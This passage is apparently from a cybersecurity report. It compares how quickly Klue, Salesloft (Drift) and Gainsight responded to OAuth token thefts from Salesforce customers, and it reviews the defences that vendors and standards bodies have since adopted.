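Sources differ by a day on when Klue revoked all customers' OAuth credentials and sent its general alert. Datadog gives 13 June, while SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Firms Impacted by Klue Supply Chain Attack* gives 12 June. LastPass, a password-manager company, also learned of the incident on 12 June. Klue may have warned customers in stages.

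| Delay | Drift, 2025 | Gainsight, 2025 | Klue, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known misuse to revocation | 12 days | 3, 11 or 27 days | 1 to 2 days |
| First known misuse to a general warning | 12 days | 3, 11 or 27 days | 1 to 2 days |
| Revocation to Salesforce's announcement that it had blocked the application | 8 days | No more than 6 days | 4 to 5 days |
| Revocation to the latest known date on which a victim learned it had lost data | At least 8 days | Not published | 13 to 14 days |

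Klue's response was much faster than Salesloft's. Klue also disabled its integrations at about the time it revoked the tokens, so its customers did not spend a week putting new tokens into a system that might still be unsafe. The gap before Salesforce's announcement on 17 June therefore mattered less than the eight days in the Drift case. Salesforce has not explained why it made the announcement five days after warning Klue.

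Some of the improvement may have been luck. The Klue attackers, who call themselves Icarus, sent a flood of requests, many of which failed. The Drift attackers spent days studying some tenants before they exported anything. Salesforce might have taken longer to notice a quieter group.

Klue's customers still had trouble finding out whether they were victims. The general alert did not name the affected companies, and on 16 June the extortionists emailed some Huntress employees, giving them 48 hours to reply. OneTrust (2026), which makes privacy-management software, said it identified the theft on 17 June. ControlUp, another software company, learned only on 26 June that its data had been accessed (*Klue Third-Party Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026). Salesforce's logs could show which tenants had received the attackers' requests, so Salesforce and Klue should have been able to tell most companies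 directly and sooner whether they were affected.

FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) names HackerOne and BeyondTrust among the companies affected through Klue. Both had lost Salesforce data through Drift ten months earlier. The second loss doesn't prove that either company ignored the first, since each would have had to secure every connected application separately.

### What the platforms and vendors have changed

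After the November theft, Gainsight began refreshing its access tokens every few hours, limiting each refresh token to one use, and restricting connections to trusted addresses. These changes would have stopped the attack it suffered, because a refresh token from 2023 would have stopped working long before anyone tested it. The address restriction would also have blocked the requests that the Drift attackers sent from their own servers.

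Gainsight also added PKCE, a check that protects the short-lived code used in the original consent procedure. A thief who intercepts the code cannot exchange it for tokens without a secret value that the application created at the start of the procedure. PKCE does not protect tokens the vendor already holds, so it would not have helped in any of these three thefts.

Klue focused on securing access to its code. It banned GitHub personal access tokens, as Salesloft had done after the Drift theft. It also moved its automated workflows to credentials that expire automatically and let those workflows run only approved actions. These measures should make it harder to insert code that steals tokens. Klue's summary does not mention any new limit on how a stolen customer token can be used.

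In September 2025 Salesforce began blocking most users from approving connected apps that their administrators had not installed. This would have hindered UNC6040's phone-based thefts, but it would not have stopped the thefts through Drift, Gainsight or Klue, because those customers had deliberately approved the apps and the attackers stole the tokens later.

Okta and other members of the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, are developing a shared profile called IPSIE, which would let companies alert one another immediately about a compromised account or token. With such a system, Salesloft's warning of 20 August could have reached Google automatically, and the Drift Email tokens might not have stayed valid for another eight days. Someone would still have to detect the theft and include every affected token in the warning.

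Detection tools, including those that Microsoft and Salesforce introduced in July 2026, may not stop a theft in time. An early alert could have given Cloudflare days to act, but only an automatic block could have stopped the theft at a Darktrace customer, which took one minute.
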